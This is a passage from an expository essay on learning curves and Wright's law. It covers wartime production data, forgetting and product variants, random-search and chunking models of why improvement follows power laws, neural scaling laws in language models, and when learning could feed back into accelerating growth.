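Suppose nobody learns from production, so b = 0. Outside progress lowers cost by 5 percent a year, demand would grow by 10 percent a year at a fixed price, and ε = 1. Output then grows by 15 percent a year while cost falls by 5 percent, so the measured exponent is 5/15, or 0.33. That implies a progress ratio of 79 percent in an industry with no learning. If the true exponent is 0.1 and the other assumptions stay the same, the measured exponent is 0.4, and a product with a progress ratio of 93 percent appears to have a ratio of 76 percent.

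In this model, outside progress makes the measured exponent too high whenever b times ε is below 1. If demand grows only because the price falls (d = 0), the measured exponent is 1/ε whatever the value of b. The slope of the curve then depends only on how customers react to prices and gives no information about the factory.

Adding time to the regression along with experience usually doesn't fix the problem, because most industries in these studies grow fairly steadily. Experience is a running total of output, which smooths out the ups and downs, so its logarithm rises in nearly a straight line over time and a regression can't separate their effects. When Nordhaus added a time trend to his own data, some of the estimated exponents changed by more than a factor of ten. His argument is good reason to think that published exponents are too high, but data of this kind can't show by how much.

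### American production in the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, Lafond and colleagues needed output that rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. They found it in American war production, where demand depended mostly on military needs. A government review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Orders surged, levelled off and then dropped, so experience did not grow smoothly and exponentially.

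Ford's monthly output of M-20 armoured cars reached 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour per vehicle kept falling as the total number built increased. This would be hard to explain if the savings had come only from producing at a high rate.

Lafond and colleagues compiled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, or for particular plants that made them. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third has indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. The table shows the learning exponent for each dataset with and without a time trend, and the share of the total fall in cost that the time trend accounts for.

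| Data | Exponent without time trend | Exponent with time trend | Share due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.25 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.19 | 0.11 | 54% |

As Nordhaus argued, estimates that ignore the time trend overstate the effect of experience. In the two datasets that measure money instead of labour, allowing for time reduces the exponent by a little under half. Some effect of experience remains in all three datasets, and Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally. Their estimates also imply weaker learning than the traditional 80 percent curve. With the time trend included, the progress ratios are about 86 percent for labour hours, 96 percent for unit costs and 93 percent for contract prices.

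The even split is an average over very different products, and the result for contract prices is its least reliable part. The effect of experience on those prices disappears in a model that gives each branch its own time trend, although the margin of error is then large. The labour figures also leave out the machinery that factories added during the war. Lafond and colleagues mention that the economist Peter Thompson had earlier used better data on capital in the yards that built Liberty cargo ships, and found that the extra capital explained most of the rise in labour productivity there.

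"Experience" in these regressions also stands for anything else that grows with output, including research. An earlier study of the chemical industry, reviewed by Lafond and colleagues, found that output and cost were most closely linked for products whose production process the company had researched. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) used shifts in demand between types of wartime aircraft to isolate the effect of new orders on the plants that made them. Extra orders raised productivity, but mostly in plants that were short of capacity. Those plants improved their production methods, outsourced some of the work and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity had less reason to look for such gains, so productivity did not rise automatically with each extra aircraft.

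The time trend covers whatever improves across all the products together, including what one industry learns from another, so it isn't a cause either. If a machine-tool maker learns from its own production and sells better tools to aircraft plants, the benefit will appear in the aircraft data as outside progress. The share that Lafond and colleagues assign to experience therefore measures how much a product gains from its own production, which may be less than an economy gains from all production.

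### Plateaus and lost know-how

Wright's formula sets no lower limit on cost, but actual products often stop getting cheaper at the predicted rate. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) reviews S-shaped alternatives, in which learning rates level off once installed capacity is high. One reason is that the parts of a product get cheaper at different rates. Suppose half the cost of a machine follows an 80 percent curve and the other half is raw material whose price never changes. The first doubling of output cuts the total cost by 10 percent. The tenth cuts it by about 2 percent, because by then the raw material makes up almost the whole cost.

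Costs can also rise again. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, and the 112th needed about one sixth as much labour as the first. Labour per aircraft then rose to a second peak with the 181st, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. Output had been very uneven, ranging from 4 to 42 aircraft a year.

Benkard explained the rise by supposing that the company gradually lost experience. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and when orders recovered it often couldn't get the same people back. An agreement with the machinists' union made this worse by letting senior workers move into vacancies or displace junior colleagues during layoffs. A single opening could lead to as many as ten job changes, each requiring retraining. In Benkard's formula, experience shrinks by a fixed fraction every month and grows by the number of aircraft built. The best estimate was a loss of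 about 4 percent a month, which leaves 61 percent of the original experience after a year.

With this loss and an allowance for differences between aircraft models, the formula fits both the fall in labour per aircraft and the later rise. The main alternative explanations for the rise are weaker. A strike in 1977 came when output was already low and had little effect on the production schedule. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, labour per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but it peaked when output was high.

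In Benkard's model, forgetting also produces a plateau. Suppose a factory loses 4 percent of its experience each month and builds the same number of aircraft every month. Its experience stops growing once it equals 25 months of production, because the factory then loses as much each month as it gains. From then on, its costs stay the same. To double its experience again, the factory would have to double its rate of output and keep it there. Wright's formula, which leaves out forgetting, predicts that costs would keep falling slowly even at a steady rate of output.

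Levitt and colleagues estimated that the car plant they studied lost between 3 and 7 percent of its experience a week, even faster than Lockheed, but including this loss barely improved the fit of their curve. Lafond and colleagues also found only a small improvement when they allowed for forgetting. Lockheed may be an extreme case. Building an airliner is labour-intensive and workers repeat some tasks only rarely, so layoffs remove much of what the company knows. A plant that has built its knowledge into its tools loses less of it when people leave.

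### Product variants

Experience with one version of a product may not carry over fully to another. In 1978 Lockheed started building an L-1011 with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the experience from building one version carried over to the other. The figure was surprisingly low for two similar models from the same plants, and Benkard treated it as an upper limit on transfer between entirely different aircraft programmes.

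Splitting production among several designs raises costs when experience doesn't fully carry over between them. For example, one company might build 800 aircraft of a single design on an 80 percent curve, while another builds 200 of each of four designs. If no experience carries over between designs, the second company's latest aircraft cost 56 percent more than the first's, because each design is two doublings behind. If 70 percent carries over, they cost only about 9 percent more.

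The car plant had a similar setback, because much of its knowledge was about building a particular variant of the car. It absorbed an entire shift of new workers without losing its gains, but each new variant started with a high defect rate. The second variant took four weeks to reach the level of the first. The third still had about 16 defects per car in the last 12 weeks of the year, compared with about 8 for the other two. During the third variant's launch, defects on the first rose by almost 30 percent, perhaps because the people who solved problems there were busy elsewhere.

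The plant also did not learn faster with the second and third variants. Their learning exponents were around 0.2, compared with about 0.3 for the first. The later variants started with fewer defects, so there was less to remove, but the figures provide no evidence that practice in launching cars made the next launch more efficient.

### Estimates and forecasts since 2025

Wright's law is still a standard planning tool, even for products with no production record. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to project the cost of later fusion plants from the cost of the first, and treats the learning rate as one of the estimate's uncertainties. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares engineers who plan the training of a large language model to Wright, with tokens (the small pieces of text a model learns from) in place of aircraft.

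The best recent evidence on whether experience itself lowers costs comes from electric car batteries, whose cost has fallen by more than 90 percent in a decade. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, inferred battery costs from a model of the car market in 13 countries that account for 95 percent of global sales. After accounting for industry-wide technological progress, production scale, input prices and the car makers' own experience in assembly, they estimated a learning rate of 9.2 percent per doubling. BloombergNEF's estimate, which relates cost to the industry's volume alone, is about 18 percent.

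The two figures come from different data, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is about what we would expect from the wartime study. It is also large enough to matter for policy. Over nine doublings, a learning rate of 18 percent lowers cost by 83 percent, while a rate of 9.2 percent lowers it by 58 percent. A government that expects a subsidy to produce the larger drop would be counting savings that may come without the subsidy or may depend on something else.

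Atouife and Jenkins show that a cost forecast can be wrong even with the right learning rate if it misjudges which producers learn from one another. They studied electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Chinese and Western companies both make the two main commercial types, which need different materials and manufacturing methods. A forecaster could assume that these four groups all learn from one another, that each learns only from its own output, or something in between. Atouife and Jenkins tried these assumptions with learning rates of 15, 20 and 25 percent, and found that reasonable choices led to widely different forecasts of future costs.

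Most of the cost of a hydrogen plant comes from supporting equipment, engineering and construction rather than the electrolyser's core. Atouife and Jenkins think that standard equipment could get cheaper everywhere as the world builds more of it, but that much of the knowledge needed for permits and construction may stay local. Each region would then have to lower those costs through its own experience. They see the same pattern in rooftop solar, where non-hardware costs are still much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

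## Why repeated improvement produces power laws

Wright's law describes how costs fall, but it doesn't explain why they follow that particular curve. The economist John Muth (1986) complained in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* that earlier theories either didn't fit the main facts or assumed what they were meant to explain. His own theory assumes little more than that people randomly try new ways of making a product and keep a new method only if it is cheaper.

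### Random search

Suppose a product costs $1,000 to make. Each attempt at improvement picks a new method at random, and its cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. The factory switches only if the new method is cheaper than the current one.

The first attempt always succeeds, and on average it cuts the cost to $500. Half of the methods are cheaper than $500, so the next success takes two attempts on average. A successful method is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $500, so the average cost falls to $250. Only a quarter of the methods are cheaper than that, so the next success takes four attempts on average. The table follows a factory that has exactly average luck at every step.

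| Success | Attempts it took | Total attempts | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $500 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | $250 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | $125 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | $62.50 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | $31.25 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 | $0.98 |

In every row, the cost equals $1,000 divided by one more than the total number of attempts. In the long run each doubling of the total halves the cost, which is a power law with a learning exponent of 1 and a progress ratio of 50 percent. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) give the exact average over many such searches as

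c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

Here t is the number of attempts and c is the cost as a fraction of its starting value. They attribute the power law to two exponentials. With each success, the cost falls by a constant fraction and the wait for the next success grows by a constant factor.

A rate equation gives the same shape. At cost c, an attempt succeeds with probability c, and a success saves c/2 on average, so the cost falls by about c²/2 per attempt. One factor of c comes from successes getting rarer as the cost falls, and the other from each success saving less money. A quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its square eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.

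Muth pointed out that random search also fits the ways production records depart from a smooth power law. Savings are smaller at first than the later power law would suggest. For example, the second attempt lowers the average cost only from 1/2 to 1/3 of its starting value, although the number of attempts has doubled. Progress is irregular, with waits between successes. Because the set of methods is fixed, the cost eventually stops falling.

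Hanson explained diminishing returns by arguing that people make the easiest improvements first. Progress also slows in Muth's model, even though nobody can tell in advance which improvements are easy. Later attempts take no more effort than earlier ones, but they are less likely to succeed because the current method has become harder to beat. The searchers also never get better at searching, so the model lacks the feedback that Good and Vinge had in mind.

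Very cheap methods may be rarer than this example assumes. McNerney and colleagues allow for this with a number γ, where the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ when c is small. The example has γ = 1, so halving the cost makes the next success twice as rare. With γ = 3, halving the cost makes it eight times as rare. The learning exponent becomes 1/γ.

### When parts depend on one another

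Most products have many parts, and changing one part often means changing others. McNerney and colleagues simplified an earlier model of this problem until they could solve it with algebra. Their product has n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process, and its cost is the sum of the components' costs. A change to any component affects d components, counting itself. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

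1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Adopt all the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise reject them all.

The cost of the whole product then falls along a power law with learning exponent

b = 1/(γd)

An example with d = 3 and γ = 1 shows why. If each of the three new costs is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, their sum is below 1 in one attempt out of 6, below 1/2 in one out of 48, and below 1/4 in one out of 384. Each halving of the cost makes the next success eight times as rare, so the factory needs about eight times as many attempts, or three doublings, to halve the cost again. Each doubling therefore multiplies the cost by the cube root of 1/2, or 0.794, which is close to Wright's figure for aircraft.

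This match is less impressive than it looks, because other values of γd give other ratios. Lockheed's 70 percent corresponds to a γd of about 2, and the 93 percent for wartime military products to about 10. The formula also relates cost to attempts, while Wright's law relates cost to units produced. The two agree only if factories make a steady number of attempts per unit, and McNerney and colleagues say there is serious debate about how best to measure innovation effort. Increasing the total number of components lengthens the slow start but does not change the exponent.

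In real designs, some parts affect many more components than others do. Engineers can improve a part by redesigning it directly or by changing it while they redesign another part. In the long run, its rate of improvement depends on the smallest group of components through which it can improve, because attempts on small groups succeed most often. The part whose smallest group is largest improves most slowly and becomes a bottleneck.

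Suppose two parts cost $50 each, and γ is 1. The first can change alone, while any change to the second involves a group of four parts. Once the power laws have set in, a 10,000-fold increase in attempts cuts the cost of the first part to half a cent. The cost of the second falls only tenfold, to $5. That is nearly the whole cost of the product, so the product now improves only as fast as the second part does.

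Bottlenecks also affect how steady progress is. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. Costs fell fairly smoothly in the design with four equally slow components, but in a design with a single bottleneck they stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. A technology's costs can therefore plateau by chance, even if engineers are trying as hard as ever.

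The obvious test is whether technologies with more interactions improve more slowly. Engineers can chart which parts of a design affect which others, but few such charts exist. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, found a usable one for only one technology with a known rate of improvement, so they turned to patents. They read 60 patents closely and found that words such as "undesirable" and "prevent" often marked places where changing one part caused problems elsewhere. They then counted six such words in the patents of 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which would rarely arise by chance. This supports the prediction, but word counts are a crude measure of interactions, and the correlation leaves about two thirds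 of the variation unexplained.

Performance in these 27 technologies grew exponentially over time. As with Wright's law, this is consistent with a power law in the number of attempts if attempts also grow exponentially. Basnet and Magee assume that usable ideas grow at a constant percentage rate as inventors combine ideas from all of science and technology. If the number of attempts grows by 30 percent a year and γ is 1, a technology with d = 1 improves by 30 percent a year, and one with d = 3 improves by about 9 percent.

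### Chunks, averages and rare situations

Random search is unlikely to explain how people get faster at pressing keys, and psychologists have explained the power law of practice in other ways. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) turned their theory of chunks into a computer program. They assumed that people process a chunk faster than its separate parts, that they learn new chunks at a constant average rate, and that larger patterns recur less often.

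The last assumption produces the slowdown. In the task they modelled, a person sees ten lights, some of them on, and presses the matching buttons. There are 1,023 possible displays. A chunk that covers two particular lights is useful in about a quarter of the trials, while a chunk that covers all ten is useful in one trial out of 1,023. The learner keeps acquiring chunks at the same pace, but each new one saves time less often.

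Rosenbloom and Newell's simulation of 72,633 trials gave a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, much like the line from people who had done more than 75,000 trials. But they had to slow the program's learning to get this result. If it had learned every available chunk, it would have mastered the whole task within three or four rounds of the 1,023 displays, so they let it learn only 1 percent of the time. They also used a simplified version of the program, because the full version took too much computation to run for long and completed nine trials with one hand.

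Averaging, as the practice data showed, can produce a power law even if nobody learns that way. In *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, Murre and Chessa (2011) supplied a mathematical proof of an effect that others had seen in simulations. They assumed that each learner's error rate after study time t is e^(−μt), an exponential approach to zero, and that the learning rate μ varies between people. If these rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that can be steep or humped, the group's average error is exactly

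(1 + st)^(−a)

where a sets the shape of the distribution and s its scale. With both equal to 1, the average learning rate is 1 and the average error is 1/(1 + t), the same formula as for Muth's random search.

At time 9, a person with the average learning rate makes about one error in 8,000 tries. The group as a whole still makes errors 10 percent of the time, and almost all of those errors come from its slowest learners.

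Murre and Chessa showed that two other distributions of learning rates, one flat and one shaped like half a bell curve, also lead to a power law in the long run. All three distributions include people who learn at rates close to zero. If the flat distribution started well above zero, the average would eventually fall exponentially instead of following a power law. The proof also applies to a single person learning many things at different rates, such as the words of a foreign language.

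A further explanation locates the cause in the task. Dmitry Novikov's *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* treats experience as the set of situations that a learner already knows how to handle. Situation k comes up with probability p_k, and in the simplest version the learner masters it the first time and never forgets it. After D trials, the chance that the next situation will be one the learner has never met is

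x(D) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D

If there are K equally common situations, this is close to e^(−D/K), an exponential approach to a limit. If there are a few common situations and a long tail of rare ones, with p_k proportional to 1/k^(1+β), it is a power law with learning exponent β/(1 + β). The table gives the chance of meeting an unfamiliar situation in two imaginary jobs, one with 100 equally common situations and one with a heavy tail where β = 1, which makes the learning exponent 1/2.

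| Trials so far | 100 equally common situations | Heavy tail of rare situations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.7% |

The job with the heavy tail is much easier at first because its most common situation makes up 61 percent of the work. But after 1,000 trials its learner is still encountering new situations, while the other learner has almost certainly seen everything. The learners are identical, and rare situations in this model are no harder to master than common ones. Rare situations delay progress only because they take so long to appear.

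Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out transfer, although psychologists regard it as central to the way people form skills.

### Neural scaling laws

Researchers who train AI models have found the same kind of curve. A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. Large studies in 2020 and 2022 established neural scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power law with the size of the model, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. The usual form is

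L = L₀ + kC^(−b)

where C is one of these three quantities and L₀ is a floor set by the unpredictability of text itself. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the exponent is often small, so a large multiple of computation buys only a modest reduction in loss. With the 2022 estimates quoted by Novikov, b is about 0.17 for computation. Each doubling then removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss takes about 60 times as much computation.

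Developers still use these laws to plan training runs, but the details have changed. The two studies gave different advice on how to divide extra computation between a larger model and more text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced the disagreement with small two-layer models and linked it to whether researchers count the parameters that represent the vocabulary. The paper also found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size, and that the popular 2022 formula for model size and data together often fits worse than other methods.

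Novikov's explanation readily applies to language models. Some facts and patterns of language appear constantly in the training text and others hardly ever, so a model needs far more text to learn the rare ones. AI researchers had already derived the exponent β/(1 + β) in this setting, and Novikov reports that separate work on assembly, debugging and repair also arrived at it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the broader idea, that scaling laws reflect statistical structure in the data, as a leading hypothesis.

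But scaling laws can arise without a heavy tail. Barkeshli and colleagues trained models to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, linked at random so that no point was much better connected than the rest. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, yet the loss fell as a power law with the amount of data, with an average exponent of about 0.75. One likely reason is that the models had to estimate probabilities. When the chance of each step is estimated by counting, sampling noise adds excess loss, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Novikov's simplest model omits this source of error because its learner masters a situation after seeing it once.

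Other work from 2026 predicts the exponent instead of fitting it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. A model can't use such a weak relationship until it has enough data to distinguish it from noise. The noise falls as 1/√D, where D is the number of training tokens. If the relationship between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−u), the model can use context up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2u)). If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−v) with longer context, the loss above the floor falls as

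D^(−v/(2u))

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated u and v for two collections of text, one of children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles. The exponents they calculated closely matched the learning curves of models trained on those texts. This is stronger evidence than a good fit from a curve with adjustable constants, because they had no free constant to adjust. The evidence covers only cases where data is the limiting factor, and both collections are far smaller than the training sets of commercial models.

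In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (September 2026) proposed that the power law comes from how language models turn scores into probabilities. A model does this repeatedly, for instance when it selects which earlier words to attend to. To put nearly all the probability on one choice, it has to make the scores larger and larger. If s is the size of the scores, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/s. Training increases s at a rate given by the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s², so s grows as the cube root of training time and the loss falls as a power law in training time with exponent 1/3. Liu and colleagues found exponents close to 1/3 in the losses of a family of open language models, and similar growth in the scores that direct attention.

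An exponent of 1/3 gives a progress ratio of 79 percent, the same as for McNerney's design with γd = 3. An aircraft factory and a language model could therefore have power-law learning curves with the same exponent for unrelated reasons.

The explanations for scaling laws can all be true at once. If several kinds of error shrink along power laws, the one with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly and eventually makes up most of the total, just as a bottleneck component comes to make up most of a product's cost. Liu and colleagues say the origin of the laws is still debated.

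### Telling the explanations apart

Novikov concludes that no one can infer how a learner works from the shape of its learning curve. He is right about the curve alone, because random search and a mixed group of exponential learners can follow exactly the same formula. But the two explanations make different predictions about things other than the curve.

If averaging across people causes the power law, it should disappear when researchers fit each person separately. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort found this for practice, and *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports it for memory in the sense of balance. In that study, when researchers fitted individuals separately, the power law's error was on average 31 percent larger than the exponential curve's. When they pooled all 921 measurements, the two fitted almost equally well. Even a power law in one person's data would not rule out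 averaging, because that person may be learning many separate things at different rates.

*Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves* (Logan, 1992) tested another theory, that practised people stop working out the answer and retrieve it from memory. In this theory, each trial adds a memory, and the first one retrieved determines the response. The mathematics is the same as in Muth's search, with the fastest of many memories in place of the cheapest of many methods. The theory predicts that the whole distribution of response times shrinks along a power law, so it can be tested on the fastest and slowest responses as well as the average.

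Novikov's explanation implies that a learner's curve should change if the mix of situations changes. This might explain why power laws fit factories better than they fit individuals in the laboratory. Experimenters usually have people repeat a small set of items about equally often, which should produce an exponential approach to a limit, while factories keep running into new problems. The explanation is harder to reconcile with the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, where good and bad stations improved by similar percentages. If common problems disappear first, the stations with the most defects should have improved by the largest percentages. The model can explain the similar percentages only if each station had its own mix of common and rare faults.

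### What would have to change for improvement to speed up

The cause of the slowdown determines what could prevent it. In Muth's model, progress slows because people draw from the same set of methods no matter how good their current method is. McNerney and colleagues remark that an intelligent designer should do better by using knowledge of science and of earlier designs. Suppose such a designer tries variations on the current method, and each variation is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to twice the current cost. Half of all attempts then find a cheaper method, however low the cost already is. The cost falls by an average of 25 percent per attempt, so improvement is exponential and does not slow down.

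Remembering earlier attempts is not enough to achieve this. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) modelled people who try repeatedly, such as scientists who keep applying for a grant. An application has many components, and each version of a component has a quality score between 0 and 1. For each component, the applicant either writes a new version, whose score is random, or reuses the best of the last k versions. If the best of those k scores is x, the applicant writes a new version with probability (1 − x)^α, so good components usually stay as they are.

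Applicants who remember nothing never improve, while those who remember everything follow Wright's law, and the time they spend on each attempt falls as a power law with exponent α/(1 + α). The outcome changes abruptly when k, the number of versions remembered, is near 1/α. With α = 0.4, an applicant who remembers two versions stagnates because they lose good components too often. One who remembers four improves at the same long-run rate as one who remembers them all.

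The exponents in this model imply that, even with perfect memory, the gap between the applicant's work and a perfect score shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is total time spent. Memory lets the applicant keep good components without rewriting them, but each new version is still a random draw. To improve faster than a power law, people have to use what they remember to make better guesses.

Yin and colleagues tested the model on 776,721 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and on records of start-up companies and terrorist attacks. The time between failures shrank roughly along a power law among applicants who eventually succeeded, but not among those who never did. The two groups had performed equally well on their first attempts. There is weaker evidence that the successful group's work also got better. For grants, chance alone would about 9 percent of the time produce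 a change as large as the one between first and second applications. The records also don't show how many earlier attempts people took into account, so they support the model only indirectly.

New possibilities can restart progress even if people keep searching at random. In Muth's model, 99 attempts cut the average cost to a hundredth of its starting value, and the next tenfold cut takes another 900. But if a scientific discovery made every available method ten times cheaper after each hundred attempts, the cost would keep falling about tenfold per hundred. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as a search within a given distribution of possibilities, which basic research shifts. With constant research effort, technology in their model eventually advances at the pace of basic knowledge, and applied research determines how far practice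 lags behind. Faster progress in technology would then require faster progress in basic science.

When a tail of rare situations causes the power law, a teacher can present those situations more often. Novikov describes a job with four situations, which make up 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the work. After 20 practice examples drawn in those proportions, the learner is unprepared for 2.4 percent of the work. If the examples are drawn equally from all four situations, the figure is 0.3 percent. With only two examples, drawing equally does worse than matching the job's proportions, because it spends too much of the practice on rare situations. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers beat power-law scaling in AI models by selecting the training data. Both approaches require knowing which examples are worth including.

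These remedies can turn a power law into exponential improvement, but they can't produce runaway growth, which requires each gain to speed up the next. Novikov's model includes a case with such feedback, in which the chance of mastering a new situation rises in proportion to the share already mastered. If all situations are equally common, learning speeds up until the learner has mastered half of them, then slows because fewer remain to be learned.

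## When learning feeds back into faster learning

Wright's law relates a factory's costs to the number of units it has made. The earlier examples assumed a steady rate of production, but workers who become more productive make more units in a day. The factory then gains experience faster, which raises productivity again. So ordinary production contains a version of the loop that Good and Vinge described, and the learning exponent b determines whether the loop is strong enough to keep progress from slowing.

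### The threshold

Let X be experience, and suppose that each worker's productivity is X^b. This is Wright's law turned upside down, since the labour per unit falls as X^(−b). A fixed workforce L then adds to experience at the rate

dX/dt = L·X^b

The factory has to make another 100 units to go from 100 to 200, and another 200 to go from 200 to 400. On an 80 percent curve, each of those later units takes 80 percent as much labour, so the second doubling takes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times as much work as the first. Every later doubling also takes 1.6 times as much work as the one before it. Each doubling cuts the labour per unit by a fifth, so with a fixed workforce, each successive cut of a fifth takes 1.6 times as long to reach as the previous one.

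The time between doublings of cumulative output stays the same only if each doubling halves the labour per unit, which is a progress ratio of 50 percent, or b = 1. If labour per unit falls by more than half, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The exact solutions agree. When b is below 1, productivity in the long run grows in proportion to

t^(b/(1−b))

which is a power law in time. When b equals 1, productivity grows exponentially. When b is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and a factory that starts at X = 1 reaches infinity at time 1/((b − 1)L).

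For an 80 percent curve, b/(1 − b) is about 0.47, so productivity roughly triples with every tenfold increase in elapsed time. The table shows the productivity of four imaginary factories, each with a fixed workforce whose experience initially grows by 10 percent a year.

| Year | b = 0.32 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
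| 20 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 40 | 1.9 | 21 | 55 | 15,600 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 512 | 22,000 | no value (infinite at year 50) |

The factory with b = 0.9 is below the threshold, so its growth rate falls, from 9 percent a year to 4.5 percent after a century. But someone who watched it for only 20 years could easily mistake its growth for exponential.

Muth's simplest random search is exactly at the threshold exponent of 1, because its cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. If every unit produced counted as one attempt, a fixed workforce would improve exponentially through blind trial and error, since cheaper production would allow ever more attempts. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the exponent is 1/(γd), which falls below 1 when parts depend on one another or cheap methods are rarer than in Muth's example.

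### Measured exponents

Nearly all measured exponents are below 1. Among the sets of estimates collected in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019), 108 for individual firms average about 1/3, and 62 for whole industries average between 0.27 and 0.47, depending on the sector. A review of 331 analyses of energy technologies and other manufacturing found no exponent as high as 1. *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing* (Groth, 2016) quotes figures for a typical case, American shipyards in the Second World War. The labour per Liberty ship fell by 12 to 24 percent with each doubling, which makes b about 0.18 to 0.40.

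The main exception that Pueyo discusses is a study of Indian firms, in which a large share of 1,938 estimates were above 1. He thinks many of these firms were quickly adopting techniques that others already used, which can't continue once they have caught up. Another large share of the estimates were negative, so the estimates reflect much besides learning.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives exponents for 51 products, 44 of which are below 1. The two highest are 2.8 for cars and 2.6 for milk. The exponent is roughly the yearly rate of improvement in performance divided by the yearly growth rate of experience, so a high exponent can reflect slow growth in experience rather than fast learning. For milk, performance improved by only about 2 percent a year, but production grew by less than 1 percent a year, so experience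 grew slowly too.

Computer hardware comes closest to a real exception. In the same data, the exponent is 0.68 for memory chips, 0.85 for transistors and 0.91 for hard disks. The cost of hard disks fell by about 45 percent a year while output rose by about 80 percent, so total spending on them barely changed. This looks like a loop at the threshold, in which fixed effort produces exponential progress. But Nordhaus's objection to learning curves applies fully here, because constant spending gives a measured exponent close to 1 whatever makes the cost fall.

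Pueyo reports that Nordhaus puts realistic exponents between 0 and 0.5. Even at 0.5, a fixed workforce's productivity rises only in a straight line. A whole economy's exponent might be higher than a single factory's, because companies also learn from one another. Groth guesses that this at most doubles the exponent, and considers anything above about two thirds fairly implausible. He calls these considerations casual, and nobody has measured the economy-wide exponent directly. To reach the threshold, it would have to be about three times the usual factory exponent.

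### When the workforce grows

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow built a model of a whole economy around learning from experience. Until then, economists had treated technological progress as a trend that would continue. Arrow called such projections "basically a confession of ignorance" in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. He took an exponent of about 1/3 from Wright's study of aircraft. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that he got the idea from psychology that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Arrow therefore measured experience by a society's total investment to date, since new equipment keeps creating new problems.

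The long-run result follows from the threshold equation. Experience grows at the percentage rate L·X^(b−1). When b is below 1, the second factor shrinks as experience accumulates, so the rate can hold steady only if the workforce L grows enough to make up for it. If the workforce grows at rate n, experience ends up growing at n/(1 − b), and productivity at

bn/(1 − b)

With an 80 percent curve and a workforce that grows by 1 percent a year, productivity grows by about 0.47 percent a year. To raise productivity by 2 percent a year, the workforce would have to grow by about 4.2 percent a year, doubling every 17 years. If the workforce stops growing, productivity still rises, but its growth rate falls towards zero. A subsidy that gets factories to produce more this decade raises the level of productivity, but the growth rate later returns to the value set by b and n.

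Arrow's best-known example was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which made no new investment for 15 years while output per hour of work rose by close to 2 percent a year on average. That average doesn't show whether growth was slowing, though the case is often taken as evidence that learning can sustain growth on its own. An 80 percent learning curve with a fixed workforce would give the same average if growth slowed from about 2.7 percent in the first year to 1.5 percent in the last.

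Jovanovic (1995) thinks productivity on any single process probably has an upper limit, although it can rise by several hundred percent before reaching it. He therefore attributes long-run growth to invention. Each new product starts a new learning curve, and what people learned on earlier products may give them a head start. Whether growth lasts then depends on how hard it is to keep inventing.

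### Steady progress from growing effort

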